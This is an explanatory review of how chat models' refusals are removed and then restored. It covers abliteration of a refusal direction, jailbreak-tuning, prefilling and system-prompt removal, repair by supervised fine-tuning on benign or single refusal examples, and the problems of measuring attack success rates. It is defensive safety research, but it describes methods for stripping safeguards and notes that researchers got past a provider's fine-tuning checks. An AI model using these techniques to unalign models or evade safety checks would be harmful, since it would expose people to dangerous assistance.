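# Restoring refusals by supervised fine-tuning after a language model has been unaligned, and how long the repair lasts

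## How refusals are trained, removed and measured

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its first and longest training, on text gathered largely from the internet, enables it to continue almost any document, including one that explains how to hurt someone. To make a usable chat assistant, developers then train it further to answer ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. The harmful knowledge remains after this second training. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models* that the training merely teaches the model to refrain from responding.

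Anyone who can alter a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can therefore try to remove its refusals while keeping its knowledge. Researchers call this unalignment. Repair, or realignment, is any later step that restores the refusals. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers to given prompts, is the obvious method to try because many models first learned to refuse through SFT.

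### Where refusals come from

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) sketches the usual training pipeline, which starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on curated instruction-response pairs, some of which show a refusal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often follows. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chat model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chat model directly on the compared pairs, without the second model.

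Olmo 3, an openly released model family, offers a way to see which stage does the work, because its developers published a copy of the model after each one. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, put harmful requests from a test set called SORRY-Bench to the 7-billion-parameter copies and had a Claude model label the answers. Before any safety training 39.0% of answers were unsafe. After SFT the figure was 3.0%. DPO then raised it, and the final reinforcement learning stage brought it back down to 3.9%. On a second test set, AILuminate, the sequence ran from 35.4% to 4.8% after SFT and 9.8% at the end. (The untrained model was not refusing the other 61% of SORRY-Bench. The label "unsafe" requires substantive help, so a rambling or useless answer counts as safe.)

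In this model, then, SFT supplied nearly all of the safety, using very varied training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the same procedure, reports 2.1 million SFT examples, covering chat, mathematics, logic puzzles and much else. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets in the mixture, contributes 10,957 examples.

By contrast, the later stages mattered a good deal for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, gives its HarmBench safety score as 66.5 after SFT, 73.5 at the end of training, and 89.7 in a later release. Gong and colleagues found that Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had SFT but no preference training, gave harmful answers to 64% of their test questions before anyone had attacked it. Llama-2-7B-chat, which had both SFT and RLHF, did so for 2%. SFT can install refusals but does not always do so, and the result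 presumably depends a good deal on what the training examples contain.

### What fine-tuning changes

SFT minimizes a quantity called the negative log-likelihood of the target answers. For instructions I₁, I₂, … with target responses R₁, R₂, … and model weights θ, the loss is

L(θ) = − Σᵢ log p_θ(Rᵢ | Iᵢ)

where p_θ(Rᵢ | Iᵢ) is the probability that the model, given the instruction, would write exactly that response. If the model gives a short refusal a probability of 0.01, that example adds about 4.6 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it adds about 0.1. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the loss is a sum over tokens, and each training step shifts the weights a little to make the next token of the target likelier after the tokens before it.

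The formula has no term for safety, so SFT can train refusals or remove them, depending on whether R contains refusals or harmful answers. When Gong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on harmful answers, the share of its answers that were harmful rose from 2% to about 87%.

That result came from full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead keeps an original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so the model computes with W + BA. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and an inner width of 16, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8% as many. This doesn't make an attack less effective, since Gong and colleagues reached 88% on the same model with LoRA. Someone repairing a model can also use LoRA, but if the repair is distributed as a separate file, a user can leave it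 out.

### Two routes to unalignment

Weight orthogonalization requires no training. While an LLM processes a prompt, it maintains a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that list. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters on harmful and harmless instructions, and averaged the residual stream over each set. They subtracted the harmless average from the harmful average at every layer and at several token positions. For each model, they kept the resulting vector that best turned refusal on and off while disturbing the model least. This vector, scaled to length one, is the refusal direction r.

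Erasing r from the residual stream largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding the unscaled vector made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga. Together, these results are stronger evidence that the direction causes refusal than either is alone, because adding a direction that merely accompanied refusal would not be expected to produce it.

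The weight edit makes the erasure permanent. It replaces each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

W′ = W − rrᵀW

For example, suppose that in two dimensions r = (0.6, 0.8) and W would have written the output (1, 2). The output's component along r is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. The edit subtracts 2.2 times r, which is (1.32, 1.76), and leaves (−0.32, 0.24). The new component along r is 0.6 × (−0.32) + 0.8 × 0.24 = 0. The same holds for every input, so the edited matrix can no longer write along r. A real residual stream has thousands of dimensions and loses only this one. Practitioners usually call the technique abliteration, and Young notes later work suggesting that refusal may occupy several directions.

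Repair by SFT is possible in principle because the edit does not constrain later training. Further training adds some change ΔW to the edited matrix, and rᵀΔW need not be zero. Training can therefore restore the old component or build refusals that run along another direction. An attacker can also apply the edit again, which removes whatever the repair wrote along r. Whether the refusals survive then depends on whether they still use a direction that the attacker can find.

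The other route is jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful answers paired with jailbreak-style prompts, the kind written to get around a model's refusals. These pairs are often mixed into a much larger body of harmless text. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), also known as *Data Poisoning in LLMs: Jailbreak-Tuning and Scaling Laws*, reports that the method can raise harmful behavior by more than 60 percentage points over ordinary data poisoning, which uses harmful examples without the jailbreak style. Jailbreak-tuning brought the refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT models of the time below 4%. That work has since been moved to a separate paper, and the original now covers 24 open models between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models picked up harmful behavior from poisoned data faster than smaller ones, except in the Gemma 2 family,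 where the trend seemed to be reversed.

The weight edit requires access to the model's weights, while jailbreak-tuning requires only a service that accepts training data, so it can also be used on closed commercial models. In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) found that weight-edited models were generally more capable of harm than jailbreak-tuned ones.

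### What a repair can use

Benign data is the least specific material. It consists of ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and contains no harmful requests or refusals. It is not obvious why training on it should restore refusals, since the loss rewards only the given answers, none of which is a refusal. Any refusals that return do so as a side effect. Although benign data is a proposed repair, Gong and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning on it can damage an aligned model's refusals.

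Refusal examples train the wanted behavior directly by pairing a harmful request with the refusal the model should give. However, a model trained on them may learn to refuse too broadly. For this reason, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, mixes general instructions into its safety data, after removing every general example whose reply opens with a refusal. Without the mixture, almost all short task requests in training would be paired with refusals, and the model could easily learn to refuse short requests in general.

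That failure is called over-refusal, and a safety score alone will not reveal it. In the *Olmo 3* report, one comparison model, K2-V2 70B Instruct, scores 99.6 on harmful prompts written in a jailbreak style but 5.7 on harmless prompts in the same style. The tradeoff was far better for Olmo's own reasoning model, whose score between two releases rose from 25.6 to 71.7 on the harmful prompts and fell from 99.7 to 92.3 on the harmless ones.

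Preference pairs contain two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. For a repair, the better answer to a harmful request would be a refusal and the worse one a harmful reply. DPO raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse, measuring each probability against its value at the start of training. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three failed attempts to use DPO to stop a small Brazilian-Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. In one, training scores were near perfect, but the model refused none of 16 harmful requests held back for testing.

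They attribute the failure to DPO's training score, which compares two fixed texts, whereas a user sees what the model generates freely from the first token. If a refusal starts with a probability of one in a million and training makes it a hundred times more likely, the score improves greatly, but the model still refuses only once in ten thousand tries. SFT on refusals avoids this problem because its loss stays high until the refusal becomes probable. The failure concerns a one-billion-parameter model and small datasets, so it is weak evidence against preference training in general, but it does mean that a training curve shouldn't count as evidence of repair.

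### Who can apply a repair

A repair protects people only if the model they use is the repaired one. With a closed model, the provider decides which version people use. Customers of a commercial fine-tuning service upload data, and the provider trains the model and keeps the weights on its own machines. The provider can screen the data, test the new model, refuse to serve it, or train the refusals back in before anyone uses it. OpenAI's checks, for example, disabled some of the GPT-4o models that Bowen and colleagues had fine-tuned, although the researchers later found a way past the checks.

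Gong and colleagues argue for repairing a customer's model instead of withdrawing it because many customers mean no harm. Someone who accidentally damages the model's refusals by fine-tuning on harmless business documents still wants the model, and a repair lets the provider keep serving it.

Restoring refusals by SFT cannot stop a determined person with open weights from using an unaligned model. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), once a developer publishes a model's weights, access rules no longer apply and nobody can filter its inputs or outputs. Gong and colleagues likewise assume in their threat model that the developer of an open model can act before release but cannot intervene afterwards. Someone who deliberately unaligned a downloaded copy will not run the repair. If only the repaired version is available, they can download it and unalign it again.

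Repair can still help others who handle open models. A company that hosts other people's models for the public can repair them before putting them online, because it controls the weights it serves. A firm that has fine-tuned an open model for its own staff and found the refusals gone can also repair it. Neither is trying to defeat the repair, but their users may be, and later fine-tuning may undo it unintentionally.

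### Refusals, harmful answers and harmful ability

Refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that a judge counts as having produced harmful output. Young treats one as 100% minus the other, although the two need not add up to 100%, and detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". Young warns that this method can count an answer as a refusal because it contains "illegal", even if it goes on to help, and can miss a refusal that uses none of the listed phrases.

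*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives the example of a model that was asked for an advertisement urging children to eat laundry detergent and instead wrote a warning to parents to keep detergent away from children. The reply doesn't open with a refusal phrase, so a phrase matcher records a successful attack. Arditi and colleagues guard against this by reporting two scores, one from phrase matching and one from Llama Guard 2, a classifier trained to detect harmful text.

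A model's willingness to do harm is separate from its ability to do it. Bowen and colleagues say that misuse requires both, and Halloran calls a lower refusal rate "necessary but not sufficient" for harmful capability. Fine-tuning can produce a model that agrees to every request but gets most of them wrong. The distinction also applies to repairs, since a repaired model might refuse a direct question about an attack but still carry out the steps of one when they are presented as innocuous tasks. Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, can give harmful details in their visible reasoning and then politely refuse, so Latif and colleagues judge the reasoning and the answer separately.

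Judges disagree partly because they use different criteria. Mu (2026) compared six of them on human-labeled answers in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. HarmBench's classifier checks whether the response is an instance of a named harmful behavior. StrongREJECT first checks for a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the answer is. JADES splits the harmful question into weighted sub-questions and scores each. JailbreakBench prompts an LLM for a single overall verdict. On a set of 330 answers with outright refusals removed, more than a third of the attacks that JailbreakBench marked as successful had failed according to the human labels. JADES, the most accurate of the six, wrongly marked 3.9% of the failed attacks in that set as successful, and 5.8% in a second set.

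Those error rates are small enough to matter little for an unaligned model, but they matter a great deal for a repaired one. If a repair has brought the true ASR down to 5%, and the judge catches every harmful answer but also flags 5.8% of the harmless ones, the measured ASR will be about 10.5%. More than half of the apparent remaining harm would be the judge's mistakes, and those mistakes alone could determine which of two good repairs appears better.

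The choice of LLM used as the judge also affects the measured ASR. When Davis and colleagues kept the judging prompt fixed and changed only the model that read it, the ASR of one attack went from 6% to 88%. The judge model also guided the attack as it ran, so the gap doesn't come only from judges disagreeing about the same answers. Their test of a weight-edited Qwen model avoids this problem because the edit doesn't use a judge. Phrase matching put that model's ASR at 88%, a StrongREJECT-style rubric at 40%, and a plain yes-or-no LLM judge at 12%. An ASR means little without its judge and test set, and different studies of repair rarely use the same ones for both.

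### Four tests of durability

A repair that works at first may not last. One test is to fine-tune the repaired model on harmful data again, as an attacker would. The result depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines defenses that developers build into open models before release, and notes that for two well-known ones, RepNoise and TAR, a new random seed or a different prompt template had been enough to overturn the original conclusions. An attacker can also train for longer, so a repair that survives a hundred training steps may still fail within a thousand.

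A customer who fine-tunes the repaired model for an ordinary, harmless purpose may remove its refusals without intending to. This may well be the most common threat for a fine-tuning provider.

Resistance to training does not carry over to weight edits, so a repeated weight edit needs its own test. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested models with safeguards meant to withstand harmful fine-tuning. They used two attacks that involve no training, abliteration and prefilling. In prefilling, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. ASR rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the case.

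The last test changes the text around the request and leaves the weights alone. Prefilling is one such change, but the simplest is to vary the system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator places before the user's message. Arditi and colleagues' weight-edited Llama-2 7B had an ASR of 22.6% on HarmBench with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. The ASR of their Qwen 7B model changed little, from 79.2% with the prompt to 74.8% without. Latif and colleagues' repair method trains with a safety instruction in the prompt, but they remove it for testing because, they argue, nobody can count on the users of an open model to include it.

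## Ordinary instruction data after a weight edit

Halloran fine-tuned six weight-edited models on benign data to repair them, and all six refused harmful requests more often afterwards. If that holds generally, anyone with a standard instruction dataset could repair an edited model without writing any refusals.

The six models have between 4 and 14 billion parameters. Three are ordinary chat models and three are reasoning models, one of them DeepSeek's reasoning version of Qwen2.5-14B. Halloran made two unaligned versions of each model, one by weight orthogonalization and one by jailbreak-tuning, and ran the same tests on both. Earlier work had mostly studied one method at a time and measured only refusal rates.

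### What each method costs the model

The weight edit and jailbreak-tuning both removed most of the refusals. Llama-3.1-8B refused 98.4% of harmful requests as released, 9.9% after the weight edit and 24.9% after jailbreak-tuning. Which method removed more refusals depended on the model.

The two methods differed much more in how much they damaged the model's abilities. Halloran measured these with seven standard tests, mostly multiple-choice questions on science, common sense and general knowledge. Jailbreak-tuning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 68.3 to 58.1, while the edited version scored 68.2. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a length limit, the score fell from 79.9 to 30.9 after jailbreak-tuning but was 80.3 after the edit. On average across all tests and models, jailbreak-tuning reduced scores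 by 13.4% of their original value and the edit by 2.2%.

IFEval accounts for much of that gap. Jailbreak-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-14B's scores by 16.4% on average, but by 10.9% when IFEval is excluded. The weight edit also lowered the scores of some models. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B lost 5.4% after the edit, compared with 2.8% after jailbreak-tuning, and the reasoning version of Qwen2.5-14B lost 5.5% after the edit.

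Edited models likely keep so much of their ability for two reasons. First, the edit removes a single direction and gives the model nothing to imitate, whereas jailbreak-tuning trains the model to reproduce a particular set of answers, so it picks up their style along with their compliance. The collapse on IFEval fits this explanation, since a model that has learned to answer in one style will tend to ignore instructions to answer in another. Second, the search for a refusal direction rejects candidates whose removal would do widespread damage. The comparison in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* had the same outcome as Halloran's. Removing the refusal direction preserved the quality of answers to open-ended harmless questions better than fine-tuning did.

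Jailbreak-tuned models also made more things up. Halloran tested this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, and with 450 summaries of city council meetings per model, which GPT-4o checked against the transcripts. Most of the edited models scored close to their originals.

A model that keeps its abilities and loses its refusals is a better tool for an attacker, and Halloran checked this on two kinds of harmful work. The first was writing jailbreaks with AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated system in which one language model writes prompts to get past another model's refusals and keeps a library of the strategies that worked. The ASR in this test therefore measures how often the unaligned model succeeds against a different model, not how often someone gets harmful answers out of the unaligned model itself. The second was CyberSecEval 3, Meta's set of 1,000 requests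 for help with cyber attacks, 100 in each of ten categories such as stealing data or evading defenses, again with GPT-4o as the judge. Jailbreak-tuned models improved only inconsistently on these tasks, and the edited models were much more effective overall, so Halloran tried to repair only the edited ones.

### One pass over OpenHermes

The repair was a single pass of SFT over OpenHermes, a collection of 243,000 general instructions with answers. Refusals rose in all six models. The reasoning version of Qwen2.5-14B ended up refusing well above its original rate, which may be a sign of over-refusal. Success at writing jailbreaks fell on average, and in the reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B it fell below that of the original aligned models. According to Halloran, hallucination and general performance did not change drastically.

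Help with cyber attacks decreased in three models and increased in the other three, although a general return of refusals should have reduced it at least a little in all six. The training data includes programming exercises, which may have made the models better at answering harmful technical requests that don't trigger a refusal. Or the restored refusals may cover openly worded requests but miss technical ones. Either way, a provider who tested only the refusal rate would have approved some models that had become more useful for hacking.

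### How large was the recovery?

Halloran reports that the three chat models recovered 40.5% to 69.8% of "refusal guardrails", which could mean at least three things. Suppose the upper figure belongs to Llama-3.1-8B, whose refusal rate the edit had cut by 88.5 points, to 9.9%. If the training restored 69.8% of that loss, the repaired model refuses about 72% of harmful requests (9.9 + 0.698 × 88.5). If it added 69.8 percentage points, the rate is about 80%. If the repaired model refuses 69.8% as often as the aligned one did, the rate is about 69%.

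The 80% reading is the least likely, because Halloran usually reports changes as proportions. For example, jailbreak-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-14B's seven scores by an average of 10.7 points, or 16.4% if each fall is divided by the original score, and Halloran reports 16.4. The charts that include the repaired models also plot changes relative to the aligned model.

At the lower end, 40.5%, the same three calculations with the same starting rates give a refusal rate between 40% and 50%. The least successful of the chat-model repairs thus probably left a model that still complied with half or more of the harmful requests. Sampling error is too small to make that repair a success. Llama-3.1-8B's three published rates correspond to 308, 31 and 78 refusals out of 313, and *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026), a study of a defense against weight edits, reports that the StrongREJECT test set has 313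 prompts. If Halloran used that set, as seems likely, the margin of error on a rate near 50% is under six points either way.

The figures for jailbreak-writing are less consistent. Halloran's introduction gives the average fall in ASR as 37.5%, but the results section gives it as 45.3%. The results section also describes two reasoning models as "particularly strong" cases, with falls of 32.2% and 24.4%. Both are smaller than either average, so the figures cannot all be in the same unit. If the averages are proportional falls and the two cases are in percentage points, the two cases could still be stronger than average. For example, a drop of 32.2 points from an ASR of 60% is a proportional fall of 54%.

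That still leaves two averages for one quantity, which may come from different ways of averaging. For example, if one model's ASR falls from 80% to 60% and another's from 20% to 5%, the proportional falls are 25% and 75%, which average 50%. The mean ASR, however, falls from 50% to 32.5%, a proportional fall of only 35%. Alternatively, one of the numbers may be left over from an earlier draft. Either way, jailbreak-writing success fell by somewhere between a third and a half on average, in proportional terms, and the fall varied widely between models.

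### Were there refusals in the data?

If OpenHermes contains refusals, the repair amounts to training on refusal examples mixed with other data. If it contains none, the result is more surprising, because the model began refusing again without seeing any refusals during this fine-tuning.

Two datasets have that name. The repair very probably used the first release, and the citation of the later one, OpenHermes 2.5, in Halloran's reference list is a slip. The size matches the first release much better. *OpenHermes-7B*, a description of a model trained on that release by teknium, the developer who compiled it, gives its size as 242,000 entries, most of them written by GPT-4. *JetMoE* (2024), a report on a language model trained partly on OpenHermes 2.5, puts the later release at one million examples. An earlier paper by Halloran, *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (2024),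 also uses the plain name "OpenHermes" for a set of 242,000.

According to the same description, the filtering removed refusals by OpenAI's models, disclaimers, and "As an AI" answers. Halloran's training brought refusals back even though the data had been filtered to remove them. Under the SFT loss, almost no example rewarded the model for declining anything.

However, "almost" could still leave hundreds of refusals in the training data. If the filter looked for stock phrases, it would have missed refusals worded differently, and even one in every thousand examples would amount to 243 refusals. If Halloran did use a sample of the later release, the number could be higher, because that release includes SlimOrca, a reduced version of the OpenOrca dataset, which is known to contain some refusals. It would take an afternoon to count the refusals in the exact training file and find out how many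 there were.

Instruction-style datasets usually have the opposite effect on intact chat models, weakening their refusals, as *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found for seven such datasets. The two findings are compatible if general training moves a model towards some middling level of refusal, down from 98% or up from 10%. Ordinary instruction data would then only partly restore a badly broken model's refusals, and would slightly weaken those of a good model.

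### A second test, with one refusal in a thousand

An independent experiment supports the basic finding that refusals can return after a weight edit without anyone setting out to restore them. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, approached the matter from the other side. They were interested in developers who change a model's behavior by editing its weights and want the change to last, and they asked whether a customer's later fine-tuning would undo it. Removing refusal was one of their two test edits. (The other made answers shorter.)

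They edited five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and then trained them on 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, updating all the weights. They estimate that about 0.1% of OpenOrca's answers are explicit refusals, so each model saw roughly 260. They measured refusal on 100 harmful requests, using the model DeepSeek-V4-pro as the judge. They also gave unedited copies the same training, a control that Halloran's charts lack. The table shows the percentage of requests refused.

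| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then trained | Original, then trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 79 |
| Mean | 90 | 6 | 61 | 94 |

Refusals came back in every model, but the control shows that no model recovered fully. SOLAR's repaired rate of 62% is slightly above its original 60%, but the same training raised the unedited SOLAR to 79%, 17 points higher than the repaired model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the only model that both studies edited under the same name, the gap to the control is 48 points. Its repaired rate of 51% is also well below the 69% to 80% that Halloran's upper figure would imply. The test sets and data differ, so the exact size of that shortfall means little, but it is a reason not to treat the high end of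 Halloran's range as typical.

The three Llama models recovered least, and they had also received the more drastic edit. Glass and colleagues removed the refusal direction completely from the Llama models, but for Qwen and SOLAR they used an optimized version of the edit that weakens the direction by different amounts in different layers. A partial edit may be easier to recover from, but only one model family received the full edit and two the partial one, so the difference could equally well come from the models.

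The most interesting part of the study is what happened inside the weights. Training could have restored refusals by simply undoing the edit. To check, Glass and colleagues measured how strongly the edited matrices could write along the refusal direction r before the edit, after it, and after the training. Their recovery ratio is

ρ = (‖rᵀW_trained‖ − ‖rᵀW_edited‖) / (‖rᵀW_original‖ − ‖rᵀW_edited‖)

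The product rᵀW is a vector with one entry for each input to the matrix, and each entry measures how much that input contributes to the matrix's output along r. The double bars denote the vector's length. A complete edit makes every entry zero. If ρ is 0 after training, the edit is intact, and if ρ is 1, the matrix's output along r is as strong as it was originally.

After SFT, the models had recovered an average of 69% of the lost refusals, but ρ averaged only 0.010 and never exceeded 0.019. The little that training wrote along r barely resembled the old pattern. In the models with the complete edit, the cosine between the new list and the original averaged 0.071, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 an unrelated one. A second measure compares training's whole change to each matrix with the edit, and by that measure no run reversed more than 0.79% of the edit.

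The refusals therefore came back by another route. Glass and colleagues suggest that the models still had the mechanisms for recognizing harmful requests and declining them, and that training connected these mechanisms without using the missing direction. They did not trace the route, and they measured only the matrices that the edit had changed, so some of the recovery may be in other parts of the network. Still, someone who inspects a repaired model's weights and finds the edit in place cannot conclude that the model is still unaligned.

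Glass and colleagues also tried RLHF on the edited models, but the mean refusal rate barely changed, from 6% before to 7% after. The training data may have contained too few harmful prompts. Only roughly 0.1% of the about 107,000 prompts were harmful, so refusing would have earned a better score on about a hundred of them, and a model that refuses 6% of the time would have produced only about six refusals to reward. SFT avoids this problem because it trains the model on refusals that are already written. Glass and colleagues warn against attributing the difference between the SFT and RLHF results to the training method, since the data and settings also differed.

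Their result shows that a very small fraction of refusals, in data that nobody had chosen for safety, can do much of the repair. It does not show that strictly benign data can repair a model. They say the missing experiment is to vary the fraction of refusals and see how the recovery changes. Reducing that fraction to zero would also show whether Halloran's result depends on refusals that the OpenHermes filter missed.

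### Restored refusal or lost skill

A fall in harmful success after training can come about in two quite different ways. For a task such as writing jailbreaks,

ASR = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

where the first factor is the share of tasks that the model agrees to try and the second is its success rate on those. Take an edited model that always tries and succeeds 60% of the time. If training lowers its ASR to 36%, the model may now decline two tasks in five and be as good as ever at the rest. Or it may still attempt every task and have become worse at all of them. The proportional fall is 40% in both cases, but only the first is a repair of refusals.

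An experiment in Russinovich's *Fool's Gold* shows that the second case is a real possibility. The paper mainly studies a defense designed on the assumption that the attacker will succeed. The developer trains a model so that, if someone removes its refusals, it answers hazardous requests with confident instructions that contain a critical error. Russinovich then tested whether an attacker could remove the planted errors by training the edited model on correct, harmless material. (The paper calls this "repair" because it restores the model's usefulness to the attacker, the reverse of the word's meaning here.) To separate the effect of the defense from the effect of the training, Russinovich gave the same training to an edited Qwen3-14B without the defense. This control in effect tests whether benign data can restore refusals.

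Training on ordinary instruction data did not restore refusals. The refusal rate was zero after both 300 and 3,000 steps. But the answers to hazardous chemical and biological requests got worse. Before the training, GPT-4.1 judged that 20% of them contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail. For the control, this share was about 44% after 300 steps and 34% after 3,000, calculated from the paper's figures for the defended model and its difference from the control. Combining many sampled answers by vote produced a completely correct procedure for 18 of 24 requests before the training, 7 after 300 steps and 5 after 3,000.

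A model like this would look safer on any test that grades the quality of its harmful answers, but not on a test that counts refusals. It would be less safe than the first kind of test suggests, because it still answers every request. After the longer run, the judge found no fatal flaw in about two thirds of the answers, and a user who can check the details may get what they wanted.

Halloran's repaired models did refuse more, but their jailbreak-writing results could well reflect some lost skill too. The strongest sign is that two reasoning models fell below their own aligned originals. If refusals alone explained this, the two models would have had to refuse more jailbreak-writing tasks than they did before they were unaligned, yet the model Halloran names as exceeding its original refusal rate is a different one, the reasoning version of Qwen2.5-14B. OpenHermes consists mostly of GPT-4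 answers without long written-out reasoning, and a training pass over 243,000 of them may have taught reasoning models to think less before they write, which would make them worse at tasks like planning an attack on another model.

On the other side stand the general tests, which moved little. A model that had lost a lot of skill would normally show it there. These tests are a blunt instrument for the purpose, though, because most of them ask the model to pick an answer from a short list, and a model can go on picking correctly while getting worse at long, open-ended work. In Russinovich's experiment the damage showed in long procedures with several details that all had to be right. (The defended version of the model also lost accuracy on questions about ordinary laboratory protocols, from 41.0% to 35.9% after the longer run, so the loss was not confined to hazardous subjects.)

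The amount of refusal in the data may explain why refusals returned in Halloran's models and in those of Glass and colleagues, but not in Russinovich's. The breadth of the data may also matter, since Russinovich trained on harmless long-form answers drawn from biology protocols, which are narrower than the mixture of chat, code and reasoning in OpenHermes and OpenOrca. The training method may matter too, since Russinovich used LoRA, while Glass and colleagues updated every weight. No one has varied these factors one at a time. For anyone who needs a repair now, the practical course is to include refusals in the data rather than rely on ordinary instruction data to restore them.

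Halloran could narrow the uncertainty without any new training by using the repaired models' transcripts from the jailbreak-writing test to count how often each model declined the task. Dividing each model's ASR by the fraction of tasks it accepted would give its success rate on those tasks. If that rate matches the edited model's, the repair worked by making the model refuse more often.

### What nobody attacked or repaired

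Halloran repaired only the edited models, judging them the greater danger. The jailbreak-tuned models are a harder case, and benign data might even make them more dangerous. After jailbreak-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B answered harmful requests but followed instructions poorly, with an IFEval score of 30.9. General instruction data is what one would use to raise that score. If the data did not also restore refusals, the model would be competent again and still answer harmful requests, which is the combination that made the edited models dangerous.

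No one attacked the repaired models again, either. Halloran's tests end with the first measurement after the repair, so they don't cover renewed harmful training, later harmless training by a customer, a changed system prompt, or a second weight edit. The last gap is the most serious, because anyone who can make the first edit can make another, and each edit takes far less computing than a pass over 243,000 examples.

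Glass and colleagues did not repeat the edit, but they expect that removing the same direction again would have little effect, because their measurements suggest that the restored refusals bypass it. That would stop an attacker who reapplied a saved copy of the first edit, but a more careful attacker would compute a new refusal direction from the repaired model and remove that one. Russinovich recomputed the edit for every defended model before counting any result, and it removed the refusals each time, although the defense in those models was not designed to protect them.

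Halloran plans to add preference training after the SFT and to include examples of cyber attacks in the preference data, hoping to lower the one kind of harm that the OpenHermes repair did not reliably reduce.

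## A single refusal example after harmful fine-tuning

Glass and colleagues' edited models recovered most of their refusals after training on roughly 260 refusals among 262,144 examples. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on harmful answers, then trained each damaged model on just one refusal. They report that this fully restored the model's safety without weakening its other abilities.

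The intended setting is a commercial fine-tuning service whose customers may upload harmful data. The repair has to restore the model's refusals while preserving its ability to do the task the customer paid for.

### Choosing the example

Zhang and colleagues collected 256 harmful requests in 11 categories and had the original Llama-2-7B-Chat write a refusal to each. They chose among these pairs with a two-level optimization. The inner level is ordinary SFT on the chosen pair, and the outer level scores the model that results. Let w be a list of zeros and ones that marks the chosen pairs. The outer level minimizes

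E_harm[KL(π_θ₀ ‖ π_θ(w))] + E_task[KL(π_θ* ‖ π_θ(w))] + λ‖w‖²

where θ(w) is the model that minimizes the SFT loss on the marked pairs,

θ(w) = argmin_θ − Σᵢ wᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. θ₀ is the model as released, and θ* is the model after the customer's training. The first average is over harmful requests, and the second is over requests from the customer's task. A good pair makes the repaired model answer harmful requests as the released model would and task requests as the customer's model would. When w marks exactly one pair, the last term equals λ for every possible pair, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen.

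This is more complicated than necessary. One repair of Llama-2-7B takes about 0.02 GPU-hours, so a provider could run all 256 repairs in about five GPU-hours and keep the best.

The selected pair is a question about how to bypass system security checks and a two-sentence reply that opens "Sorry, I can't help you." The repair consists of ten passes over this one example, or ten small updates. Zhang and colleagues used the same pair in all their main experiments. A provider who reused it would not have to find the harmful part of each customer's data, which the formula would require.

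### Results on four models

The table shows the ASR after training on 100 harmful answers and again after the repair. The test set is HEx-PHI, with 330 harmful requests, and the judge is HarmBench's classifier.

| Model | As released | After harmful training | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

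The experiments also included GPT-4.1, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. The service requires at least ten examples, so this repair used ten. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0.0% to 96.4% after the harmful training and returned to 0.0% after the repair.

The repaired Llama model gave no harmful answers in 330 attempts, so its true rate on requests of this kind is probably below 1%. The repaired Mistral model still complied with 54 of the 330 requests. Zhang and colleagues count this as a full recovery because the released model had complied with 78. That is a fair standard for a repair, but a provider who applied it would be serving a model that answers about one in six harmful requests.

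A larger number of harmful examples did not make the repair harder. After fine-tuning on 1,000 of them, the ASR was 99.4% to 100% on all three open models, and training on the single refusal reduced it to 0.0% for Llama, 17.0% for Mistral and 10.6% for Qwen.

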